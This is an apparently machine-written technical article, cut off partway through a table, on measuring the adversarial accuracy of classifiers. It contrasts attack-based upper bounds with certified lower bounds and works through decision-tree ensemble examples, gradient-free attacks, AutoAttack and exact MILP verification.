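# Certifying robustness or attacking the model: two ways to measure the adversarial accuracy of classifiers

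## Adversarial accuracy and the two ways to bound it

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right even when an adversary may change each input by a limited amount. A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or one of ten numerals for a scanned digit. Developers normally judge it by its accuracy on a test set of labelled inputs not used in training. This figure, often called clean accuracy, is measured on unaltered inputs, so it can be high even if a slightly different income on a loan form would reverse the model's decision. Researchers have found small, deliberate changes that flip the output of both neural networks and models built from decision trees.

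Researchers can't measure adversarial accuracy by trying every permitted change to an input, because there are infinitely many. Instead, they either attack the model by searching for changes that cause errors, or certify it by proving that no such change exists for particular inputs. Attacks can overestimate adversarial accuracy because they can miss changes that cause errors, and certification can underestimate it because the proof method can be too cautious.

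### Perturbations and threat models

An input is a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xd), one for each feature, and a perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the adversary adds to it. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any feature, so δ = (0.03, −0.05, 0) has size 0.05. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes (0.08 in this case), and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length (about 0.058).

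The perturbation size ε is the largest change the adversary can make to an input, measured in the stated norm. Under ℓ∞, the adversary can move x to any point in a box centred on x with sides of length 2ε. Most studies of tree models first rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.05 is a twentieth of each feature's range. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) also requires the altered input to stay inside that range. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) lets the user set separate limits for raising and lowering each feature, although its experiments use the same ε for every limit.

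A threat model specifies what the adversary may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. Vos and Verwer assume a white-box adversary, one who knows the model completely. How well an attack works depends heavily on this knowledge, but a proof that covers the whole ℓ∞ box holds whatever the adversary knows, because it shows that the box contains no harmful input. The proof does not establish whether the box describes any real adversary.

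### Decision trees and ensembles

A decision tree classifies an input by a sequence of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. The input goes left if the feature is at most the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf that holds a class or a number. A tree with a single test is called a stump. Because each test uses only one feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf fill an axis-aligned box, called the leaf box. The tree's output is constant inside a leaf box and jumps at its edges. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that verification techniques for neural networks do not carry over directly to such step functions.

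Most practical tree models are ensembles. A random forest trains many trees on varied samples of the data and lets them vote or averages their outputs. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to what the existing sum still gets wrong. With two classes, both kinds come down to the same rule, as Chen and colleagues note. Every tree contributes the value v_t(x) of the leaf that x reaches, and the sign of the total decides the class:

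F(x) = v_1(x) + v_2(x) + … + v_T(x)

Majority voting is the special case in which every leaf value is +1 or −1.

### What an attack finds and what a certificate proves

Write f(x) for the class that the model gives to x. The minimal adversarial perturbation r* is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different class:

r*(x) = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Strictly speaking, the minimum may be a limit. If the class changes only when a feature exceeds 0.6, an input at 0.5 has to move by more than 0.1, but any amount more is enough, so r* is 0.1. Software deals with this by adding a tiny constant.

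An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction. If it finds one of size 0.08, then r* is at most 0.08, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered input. The search may have missed a smaller perturbation, so it gives only an upper bound on r*. A verifier either computes r* exactly or derives a lower bound on it. If that lower bound is 0.05, r* is between 0.05 and 0.08.

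Many tools fix ε in advance and check whether any input within distance ε of x gets a different class. A proof that none does is a certificate for x at ε. Repeating the check in a binary search over ε gives r* to any desired precision. Ten halvings of the range from 0 to 1 leave an interval about 0.001 wide.

A sound verifier never certifies an input that the adversary can attack within the threat model. A complete verifier, given enough time, certifies every robust input and never returns "unknown". Exact verification is both sound and complete, but its running time on tree ensembles can grow exponentially with the size of the model. For this reason, there are also sound but incomplete methods, which issue approximate certificates and may return "unknown" for a robust input.

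Not every paper calls that outcome "unknown". *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro et al., 2023) describes incomplete verifiers as methods that may incorrectly report an attack on a secure input. "Unknown" is the safer reading, because a failed proof does not produce an altered input to test on the model.

Work on neural networks makes the same distinction between testing and proof. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates empirical defences, which often work but may fail against a more sophisticated attack, from certified ones, which guarantee that no adversarial input exists within a stated radius. It divides certified defences into deterministic methods and probabilistic ones, whose certificates have some chance of being wrong.

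### Why the truth lies between the two measurements

To pass from single inputs to a test set, fix the model, the norm, ε, and n test inputs x_i with true labels y_i. Adversarial accuracy is then

AdvAcc(ε) = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(x′) = y_i for every allowed x′ within distance ε of x_i

The unaltered input is one of the allowed x′, so the model must classify it correctly too. Adversarial accuracy lies between two measurable quantities. Certified accuracy, the lower bound, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at ε. Empirical robust accuracy, the upper bound, is the share that the model classifies correctly and on which a given attack fails.

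The ordering follows from comparing three sets of test inputs. Let C be the set of inputs that the classifier gets right and that are certified, R the set of inputs that count towards adversarial accuracy, and S the set of inputs that the classifier gets right and on which the attack fails.

Take any input in C. The model gives it the right class, and because the verifier is sound, no allowed perturbation changes that class. The input therefore belongs to R. Now take any input in R. No allowed perturbation produces an error on it, so the attack, whatever its method, cannot have found one, and the input belongs to S. Every member of C is in R and every member of R is in S. Dividing the sizes of the sets by n gives

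certified accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Consider a test set of 100 points. The model classifies 90 correctly, a verifier certifies 70 of these, and 78 survive an attack.

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any perturbation | 10 |
| Correct, but the attack succeeds | 12 |
| Correct, attack fails, no certificate | 8 |
| Correct and certified | 70 |

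Adversarial accuracy lies between 70% and 78%. Each of the eight undecided points is either robust, but the verifier was too weak to prove it, or vulnerable to a perturbation that the attack missed. A better attack can only lower the upper bound, and a better verifier can only raise the lower bound. An exact method would determine whether each of the eight is robust.

The argument holds only if the attack and the certificate allow the same perturbations and use the same test inputs. If the attack may leave the range from 0 to 1 and the certificate assumes that it may not, the lower bound can exceed the upper bound. This can also happen when the two methods run on different test inputs, because the inequality holds for each input but not necessarily between averages over different samples. Test inputs differ in practice because exact methods are slow. Chen and colleagues averaged r* over only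 50 examples where their exact solver took too long, and over 500 elsewhere.

Some papers count errors instead of correct answers, which reverses the bounds. For Andriushchenko and Hein, an attack gives a lower bound on robust test error and a certificate gives an upper bound. Their results for ordinary boosted trees on cod-rna, a two-class dataset with eight features, show how loose an approximate certificate can be. At ε = 0.025, the test error was 3.4%, the exact robust test error was 37.6%, and the certified upper bound was 47.1%. The corresponding accuracies are 96.6% clean, 62.4% adversarial and 52.9% certified, so the certificate alone would underestimate adversarial accuracy by 9.5 percentage points.

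For neural networks, there is often no exact value to compare the bounds with. In the same paper's comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an attack gives a lower bound of 7.95% on one convolutional network's robust error at ε = 0.3, and a certificate gives an upper bound of 19.32%. The network's adversarial accuracy is therefore between about 81% and 92%.

### Stability and correctness

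Papers use "adversarial accuracy" for two different quantities, which Calzavara and colleagues call stability and robustness. A classifier is stable on an input if no allowed perturbation changes its prediction. It is robust on that input if it is stable and its prediction is correct. A classifier that always predicts the same class is useless but stable on every input. It is robust only on the inputs that belong to that class.

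The share of stable inputs is never lower than the share of robust inputs, because it also includes misclassified inputs whose prediction no allowed perturbation can change. In the example of 100 points, suppose that exact verification puts adversarial accuracy at 74% and that six of the ten misclassified points are also stable. The stable share is then 80%, above the 78% that survived the attack, so someone who confuses the two definitions could think that this correct upper bound on adversarial accuracy is wrong.

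A paper's printed definition may not settle which quantity it reports. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) defines adversarial accuracy as the fraction of samples on which no perturbation up to ε changes the prediction. This is stability, because the definition does not involve the true label. The results, however, suggest that the reported figure counts only correct predictions. Across 42 combinations of dataset and training method, adversarial accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, and in six cases the two are equal to two decimals. Four of those six are on the Adult dataset, where the values are 0.81 or 0.85. If the figure were stability, a value of 0.85 would mean that the prediction changes for about 15% of inputs within a perturbation of 0.0033, and that this share happens to match the model's error rate. A similar coincidence would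 have to occur in all four Adult cases. If the figure counts only correct predictions, the two values match because the prediction changes for practically none of the correctly classified inputs.

Their formula for the success rate of an adversary leads to the same conclusion. Gerlach and colleagues define it as

η(ε) = 1 − AdvAcc(ε) / Acc

where Acc is clean accuracy. A constant classifier that is right on 80% of inputs would, under the stability definition, have η = 1 − 1/0.8 = −0.25, and a negative success rate makes no sense. They evidently computed the share of inputs that are both stable and correct, though this is an inference from the published numbers. The software in this field tends to work the same way. In the usage example on PyPI's *groot-trees* page, which documents a toolkit for training robust trees, the function for adversarial accuracy takes the true labels as an argument.

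From here on, adversarial accuracy counts an input only if the model classifies it both correctly and robustly. Gerlach and colleagues observe that a model can still gain robustness easily by mostly predicting the majority class. On a dataset where 80% of inputs share a label, a classifier that always predicts that label has an adversarial accuracy of 80%. Adversarial accuracy therefore means little without the clean accuracy and the class proportions.

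Sometimes no classifier can reach 100% adversarial accuracy. If two test inputs have different labels and their boxes overlap, the adversary can move both to the same point. Any classifier gives that point a single class, so it must fail on at least one of the two. Vos and Verwer use this to compute an upper bound for all classifiers. They link each pair of inputs with different labels and overlapping boxes, then find the largest set of links in which no input appears twice. Each link in this set forces at least one separate error, so if there are 5 links among 100 test inputs, no classifier can exceed 95% adversarial accuracy at that ε. They used the bound to choose sensible values of ε for their experiments, since a low score may reflect an unreasonable ε more than a weak model.

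### A three-tree example

A small ensemble of three stumps can show how the different methods work. Its inputs are points (x1, x2) in the unit square.

| Tree | Test | Value if true | Value if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | x1 ≤ 0.6 | +1 | −1 |
| Tree 2 | x1 ≤ 0.4 | −1 | +1 |
| Tree 3 | x2 ≤ 0.9 | +0.5 | −1 |

The ensemble adds the three values. The class is positive if the sum is above 0 and negative if it is 0 or less.

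The example input is (0.5, 0.5), and its true label is positive. Tree 1 contributes +1 because 0.5 is below 0.6, Tree 2 contributes +1 because 0.5 is above 0.4, and Tree 3 contributes +0.5. The score is 2.5, so the classification is correct. An adversary with perturbation size ε may move each coordinate by up to ε without leaving the square, and succeeds if it reaches any point where the score is 0 or less. An attack has to find such a point, while a certificate has to prove that none is within reach.

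## What an attack can and cannot show

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at one input, however the attacker found the perturbation. When an attack fails, it shows only that one search, with its particular settings and amount of computation, found no such perturbation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as an asymmetry in which an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

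### Random search on the three-tree example

The simplest attack draws points uniformly at random from the allowed box and runs the model on each. In the three-tree example, the input (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 2.5, and the adversary needs a score of 0 or less. Moving only x1, to 0.4 or below or to above 0.6, makes Trees 1 and 2 cancel out and leaves a score of 0.5. Moving only x2, to above 0.9, leaves a score of 1. Only the two changes together bring the score to −1. The harmful inputs therefore fill two rectangles, at the top left and top right of the square. x2 has to rise by 0.4 to reach either rectangle, so r* is 0.4.

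At ε = 0.45, the allowed box runs from 0.05 to 0.95 on both axes and has an area of 0.81. The harmful part of it is 0.05 high and 0.7 wide in total, which gives an area of 0.035, or 4.3% of the box. A single draw misses it with probability 0.957, and 50 independent draws all miss it with probability 0.957^50, or about 11%. The odds get much worse as ε approaches r*:

| ε | Share of the box that changes the class | Chance that all 50 draws miss |
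|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.3% | 11% |
| 0.41 | 0.9% | 63% |
| 0.401 | 0.09% | 95% |

The input is vulnerable in every row, but at ε = 0.39 it is robust, and 50 draws find no adversarial example. At ε = 0.401, 50 draws also find none 95 times out of 100, and the attack's output is then the same as at ε = 0.39.

Misses of this kind do not average out over a test set, because each one raises the measured accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 100 test inputs correctly and each has the same surroundings as (0.5, 0.5). Adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.41 is then 0%, but with 50 draws per input, empirical robust accuracy would be about 63%.

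Fifty failures are some evidence that little of the box is harmful. If more than 6% of it were, 50 uniform draws would find a harmful point more than 95% of the time. But robustness requires that no point in the box be harmful, and an adversary has no reason to pick points at random. With many features, the harmful share can also be far too small to find by sampling. If an error required each of ten features to land in the outer tenth of its allowed range, only one point in ten billion would cause it.

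### Why gradient attacks fail on trees

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which is how fast a score changes as each feature changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error and moves the point back into the allowed box whenever it leaves.

A tree ensemble's score is flat between thresholds, so its gradient is zero there and undefined at the thresholds. At (0.5, 0.5), both slopes are zero and stay zero after any small step, so PGD would never move and would count the input as robust at every ε. Run on a whole test set, it would return an empirical robust accuracy equal to clean accuracy, which is a valid but useless upper bound. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) identifies these flat regions as the main difficulty, because they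 can be large enough to make small continuous steps inefficient.

An attacker who can see the score as well as the class can do much better than uniform sampling. The Cube attack, which Andriushchenko and Hein proposed alongside their certificates, moves a few randomly chosen features to the edge of the allowed box and keeps the change if the score moves towards the wrong class. At ε = 0.41 in the three-tree example, moving x1 to 0.91 lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, so the attack keeps the change. Moving x2 to 0.91 then lowers the score to −1. The attack normally finds an adversarial example within a handful of proposals, while 50 uniform draws fail to find one 63% of the time. It has no theoretical guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues found it unreliable on some datasets.

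### Attacks that see only the predicted label

Many deployed systems return a decision without a score. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le et al., 2018) presents an attack for an adversary who can only submit inputs and see the predicted class. A small change to the input usually doesn't change the label, so the label alone doesn't show which small changes bring the input closer to a different class. The attack therefore searches for the direction θ that minimizes g(θ), the distance from the original input x to the point where the class first changes along θ.

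The attack can compute g from label queries alone. It tests evenly spaced points along the ray until the class changes, then narrows down the crossing by binary search. To improve the direction, it adds a small random vector to θ, computes g again, and uses the change in g to estimate a slope. Because a single estimate is noisy, Cheng and colleagues average 20 of them before each step.

This works on models with jumps because g is usually continuous even when the model is not. In the three-tree example, take the ray along which x1 and x2 rise equally. The class changes at (0.9, 0.9), an ℓ2 distance of 0.57. If x1 rises half as fast as x2, the class changes at (0.7, 0.9), a distance of 0.45. If x1 rises a quarter as fast, it changes at (0.6, 0.9), a distance of 0.41, which is the minimum. If x1 rises more slowly still, the ray is in the safe middle strip when x2 reaches 0.9 and has to go further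 before the class changes. If x1 rises less than a fifth as fast as x2, the ray leaves the square before the class changes, and g has no value.

Cheng and colleagues found small perturbations for a gradient-boosted model within 30,000 queries. On a convolutional network trained on MNIST, their attack reached an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.01 with about 126,000 queries, compared with 0.99 for a well-known attack with full access to the network. *Sign-OPT* (2019) reduced the number of queries by estimating only whether a change of direction increases or decreases the distance to the decision boundary, which takes one query.

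Their convergence proof applies only loosely to trees, because it assumes that g varies smoothly, and in the three-tree example the best direction is at a kink. The proof also guarantees only that the search will settle on a direction that small changes do not improve, and a quite different direction may reach the boundary in a much shorter distance. Zhang and colleagues explain why searches get stuck this way so often with trees. The boundary between classes is shaped like a staircase, and an attack that follows it may have to move further from the original input before it can reach a closer corner. The attack stays where it is because it rejects any step that increases the distance.

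### Moving between combinations of leaves

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of a tree ensemble's stepwise output by searching over leaves. Each input reaches one leaf in every tree. The inputs that reach the same combination of leaves fill an axis-aligned box, the overlap of the leaf boxes, and the ensemble gives them all the same output. One evaluation therefore covers the whole box, and the point in it closest to the original input can be found with a simple calculation for each feature.

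The attack starts from 20 random inputs that the model gets wrong and uses binary search to pull each one towards the original input. It then runs a greedy search from each result. At each step, it lists the leaf combinations that differ from the current one in a single tree, and keeps those whose leaf boxes all overlap and that the model still gets wrong. It moves to the one closest to the original input if that is closer than the current one, and stops otherwise. The distance from the original input to the closest of the 20 results is the upper bound on r*.

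Suppose the search in the three-tree example starts at (0.95, 0.97). The combination there covers every point with x1 above 0.6 and x2 above 0.9, so the closest point is just past (0.6, 0.9). The attack has found r* = 0.4 without taking a step. The search then stops, because changing the leaf of Tree 1 or Tree 3 restores the positive class, and changing the leaf of Tree 2 would require x1 to be both above 0.6 and at most 0.4, which is impossible.

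The attack can fail if we raise the threshold of Tree 1 from 0.6 to 0.8 and measure distance in ℓ2. The harmful rectangle on the right is then 0.5 away, and the one on the left is still 0.41 away. A search that starts on the right cannot reach the left one, because every combination one leaf away is either impossible or correctly classified, so it reports 0.5 instead of 0.41. Using several starting points reduces this risk, as does randomly disturbing the best point found and continuing the search if the new point is better.

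Changing one leaf at a time is a compromise between speed and coverage. Zhang and colleagues compared three sets of permitted moves on boosted trees for MNIST, without the random disturbance. Moving a single feature across its nearest threshold gave an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.229. Trying every leaf of every tree, and moving the input to reach it, gave 0.081 but took 2.37 seconds per input. The leaf-combination attack, which changes one leaf at a time, gave 0.108 in 0.105 seconds. Much of its speed comes from a proof that each step only needs to consider the trees whose leaf-box edges keep the closest point from moving nearer to the original. On an MNIST model with 400 trees, this left an average of about 368 combinations to check per step, and the search took about 159 steps.

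Tree ensembles also make it possible to compare an attack with the true r*. Zhang and colleagues computed it with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an exact method that describes the ensemble by linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. All but one of the boosted models came from Chen and colleagues' work on verification. These are some of the ℓ∞ results for ordinary boosted trees, with features rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

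| Dataset | Average found by the attack | Average exact r* | Ratio | Attack time per input | MILP time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.235 | 0.222 | 1.06 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
| covtype | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.14 | 0.038 s | 10 min |
| MNIST | 0.029 | 0.014 | 2.07 | 0.237 s | 375 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.028 | 0.013 | 2.15 | 0.370 s | 15 min |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.036 s | 52 min |

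The ratio ranged from 1.00 to 2.15 across all nine datasets. It was lower on boosted trees trained to be robust (1.01 to 1.43) and on random forests in the ℓ2 norm (1.00 to 1.07). Other attacks did worse. On the MNIST model in the table, the average perturbation was 4 times the exact value for Cube and about 14 times for Sign-OPT.

The ratios are less precise than they look. In the slow cases, MILP ran on 50 test inputs and the attack on 500, so the two averages cover different samples. The published ratios also appear to come from rounded averages. Both HIGGS averages are rounded to 0.004, so they could differ by more than 20% even though the ratio is given as 1.00. The factor of two on the image datasets is too large for rounding to explain, and it affects accuracy figures. For example, if an input has r* = 0.014 but the attack finds no adversarial perturbation smaller than 0.029, the input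 is counted as surviving at ε = 0.02 although it is vulnerable, and the attack's output would not reveal the mistake.

### Defences that fell to better attacks

Researchers have repeatedly overestimated the robustness of neural networks because their attacks failed. By 2018, they routinely tested defences against iterative gradient attacks, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues showed that many of these defences had only made the gradient useless to the attacker, and that inputs that fooled the classifier still existed. This is generally called gradient masking, and they use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence necessarily causes it.

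"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways a defence can hide useful gradients from an attacker, and an attack for each. Some defences process the input with a step that has no usable gradient, such as one that removes noise. The attack runs that step normally when computing the output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences add randomness, which makes any single gradient misleading, so the attack averages gradients over many random draws. A third group passes the input through a long optimisation loop in which gradients become extremely small or large. The attack avoids the loop by rewriting the problem in different variables.

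Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed, without proof, that its defence was robust against an adversary with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when each defence was used alone, and defeated the seventh partially, reducing accuracy to 55%. The attacks stayed within the perturbation limits that each paper claimed its defence could withstand. The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples and kept accuracies of 47% and 15% under attack.

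The same paper lists checks that can reveal a weak evaluation. An attack without gradients should not beat one that has them. Random sampling of 100,000 points should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every input. PGD on a tree ensemble fails this last check because it never succeeds, however large the perturbation. An attack that passes all the checks may still be weak because, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, they may not cover every case of masking.

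Attacks continued to break defences after 2018. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, cite Athalye and colleagues and a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues as evidence of a "cat-and-mouse" cycle. They note that adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence, have often beaten randomised defences by averaging over the defences' internal noise.

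Part of the problem was that each team chose and tuned the attack on its own defence. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients. An input counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

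For a 2019 defence, the developers reported 62.5% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Square Attack alone gives 66.6%, the strongest single attack gives 59.54%, and AutoAttack's four attacks together give 59.53%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that across more than 50 models, AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original evaluations in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. For another CIFAR-10 defence, the published accuracy was 52.81% and AutoAttack gave 52.84%, so AutoAttack does not always give the lowest known figure.

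### How reliable standard attacks are now

AutoAttack has become the standard attack for measuring the adversarial accuracy of image classifiers. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank robust models, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 186 models on that leaderboard across four combinations of dataset and perturbation limit.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested how much AutoAttack still misses. They ran other gradient attacks on 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They used 17 of the networks to work out how best to divide a budget of 12,000 queries per input among these attacks, then compared the result with AutoAttack on the other 13, using 1,000 images for each comparison.

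Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack did as well as the new combination or slightly better, by 0.2 percentage points on average. Under ℓ2, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks and lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. On one ImageNet model, measured accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, so nearly a quarter of the images that survived AutoAttack were not robust. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 queries per image on that model, so some of the difference comes from the new combination's extra queries. Still, nobody could have told from the 20.3% alone that it was so far off.

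Under ℓ∞, two differently built sets of attacks give almost the same figure, which is encouraging but does not show that the figure is the true adversarial accuracy. Scionis and colleagues call their reference an empirical estimate, the best result from a particular pool of attacks. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples.

An attack's implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a benchmark of 102 attacks on nine networks. The benchmark scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result of all attacks combined, over a range of ε. On CIFAR-10, the step-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because the implementations differed in details such as the number of restarts and the measure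 of error. The same model would therefore appear more robust when tested with the second library.

Deliberate shortcuts have a smaller effect. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. This difference is harmless when every model in a comparison faces the same shortened attack, but misleading if a reader compares the accuracies with RobustBench's.

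Gradient masking also still occurs. *Auto-ART* cites findings that TRADES, a well-established robust training method, can mask gradients with some combinations of batch size and learning rate. It also cites work on defences that clean each input with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. Earlier tests had overstated the robustness of these defences because they computed gradients incorrectly and ran the random cleaning step only once.

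For standard robustly trained image networks under ℓ∞, a correct run of AutoAttack probably comes close to what the best known attacks can achieve. The evidence is weaker for other norms and unusual defences, and it barely applies to tree ensembles. Scionis and colleagues warn that their gradient attacks cannot faithfully evaluate models with non-differentiable components, and tree ensembles are made entirely of such components.

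### The case for attacks

The main practical advantage of attacks is that they run on any model. The method of Cheng and colleagues needs only predicted labels, so it works equally well on a neural network, a boosted ensemble or a commercial service whose internals are secret. A certificate needs the full model and a proof method suited to the model's structure. Attacks also remain feasible as models grow. On a boosted ensemble for HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million training examples, the leaf-combination attack took 0.036 seconds per input.

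An attack also produces an actual input that causes an error. A developer can see which features changed and judge whether anyone could make that change in practice. The developer can also add the input to the training data. The inventors of the MILP method tried this on boosted trees and called it adversarial boosting. The MILP method returns the closest input that causes an error, along with its distance, which is why *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) lists it among the attacks.

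Attacks can follow threat models that are hard to express as a limit on how much each input value can change. For example, an evaluator can limit the attacker to a thousand label queries, or allow only edits that keep a malicious program working. The evaluator only needs to generate permitted changes and test them, whereas a proof needs a mathematical description of all of them. If a limited attack succeeds, that is strong evidence of danger, because an adversary with more access could do at least as well. If it fails, the result shows only that this method did not succeed within its budget.

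An attack can also expose a faulty certificate, because a single success inside the certified region proves that the theory, the code or the arithmetic is wrong. Lai and colleagues describe how such errors can arise in neural networks that limit how fast their output can change. If the output changes by at most L times the change in the input, the certified ℓ2 radius is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2·L. Developers design the layers to keep L at 1, but two leading designs only approximate the required calculation and can exceed that limit. With a score gap of 0.7 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.49. If L is really 1.5, the formula gives only 0.33, and an attack that succeeds with a perturbation of 0.4 would reveal the error.

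## Exact verification of decision trees and tree ensembles

An exact verifier closes the gap between the two bounds on adversarial accuracy. Tree models allow this because they have finitely many leaves, and the verifier can treat all points that reach the same leaves as one group. A single tree has one group per leaf. In an ensemble, each group corresponds to a combination of one leaf from each tree, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

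### One tree

For example, a tree on the unit square might first test whether x1 ≤ 0.6. If so, it then tests whether x2 ≤ 0.9; otherwise, it tests whether x2 ≤ 0.7. Points that pass the second test reach a positive leaf, and the others reach a negative one. The tree classifies the input (0.5, 0.5) as positive.

The verifier first computes the leaf boxes. It starts at the root with the whole square. Each test splits the interval of one feature at the threshold, so the left child keeps the lower part and the right child keeps the upper part. The intervals that remain at a leaf form its box. The verifier then computes how far each feature must shift for the point to enter the box. If the box runs from l to u on feature j, the shift is 0 when x_j is inside that interval, l − x_j when it is too low, and x_j − u when it is too high. The ℓ∞ distance to the box is the largest of these shifts.

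| Leaf | Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Class | Shifts | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 0.6 | up to 0.9 | positive | 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | up to 0.6 | above 0.9 | negative | 0, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | above 0.6 | up to 0.7 | positive | 0.1, 0 | 0.1 |
| D | above 0.6 | above 0.7 | negative | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 |

For a single tree, r* is the smallest distance to a leaf with a different class. Leaf C is closer than leaf D, but it is positive, like the input, so r* is the distance to leaf D, which is 0.2.

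Computing and storing all the boxes for a tree with n nodes and d features takes time proportional to n × d. Chen and colleagues give a faster version that takes time proportional to n. It walks through the tree once and keeps only the current intervals and the largest shift so far. On the way to leaf D, this shift is 0 at the root, 0.1 after the first test and 0.2 after the second. Each test affects one feature, so each step takes constant time. If ε is fixed in advance, the walk can skip every branch that is more than ε away.

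The same method works for a single tree under other norms. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the closest point in a box is the same whatever the norm, because each feature moves to the nearest point in its interval. Only the formula for combining the shifts changes. Leaf D is 0.3 away in ℓ1 and about 0.22 in ℓ2.

### Combining leaves from several trees

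An ensemble classifies an input by adding up the values of the leaves it reaches, one in each tree. The verifier therefore has to find the nearest combination of leaves whose values add up to the wrong class, rather than the nearest single leaf with the wrong label. Many combinations are impossible, because an input can reach several leaves only if their boxes share a point.

The three-tree example from the start has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Two of them need x1 to be above 0.6 for Tree 1 and at most 0.4 for Tree 2, so no input reaches them. These are the other six, with their distances from the input (0.5, 0.5):

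| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Values of Trees 1, 2, 3 | Score | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.4 | up to 0.9 | +1, −1, +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | up to 0.9 | +1, +1, +0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| above 0.6 | up to 0.9 | −1, +1, +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| up to 0.4 | above 0.9 | +1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | above 0.9 | +1, +1, −1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| above 0.6 | above 0.9 | −1, +1, −1 | −1 | 0.4 |

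At ε = 0.2, the adversary can move each coordinate between 0.3 and 0.7. It can reach only the first three combinations, whose scores of 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5 are all positive, so the input is robust. The nearest combinations with a score of 0 or less are 0.4 away, so r* is exactly 0.4. Fifty random draws usually gave the same result at ε = 0.39 and ε = 0.401, but the table proves that the input is robust at 0.39 and vulnerable at 0.401.

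Listing every combination works only for tiny models. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight leaves each has 8^100 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Exact methods for larger ensembles therefore try to rule out large numbers of combinations at once.

### The mixed-integer program

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) writes the search for r* as a MILP, so a standard solver can find the optimum and prove that it is optimal.

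The program describes the altered input through the outcomes of the tests. It has one binary variable for each test, equal to 1 if the altered input passes and 0 if it fails. If several trees contain the same test, they share a variable. Each leaf also has a variable, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches it. For the three-tree example, let p1, p2 and p3 be the outcomes of the tests x1 ≤ 0.6, x1 ≤ 0.4 and x2 ≤ 0.9. Let a1 be the variable for the leaf that Tree 1 assigns to inputs that pass its test, b1 the variable for its other leaf, and so on for the other trees. The task is to minimise the distance r under these constraints:

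| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
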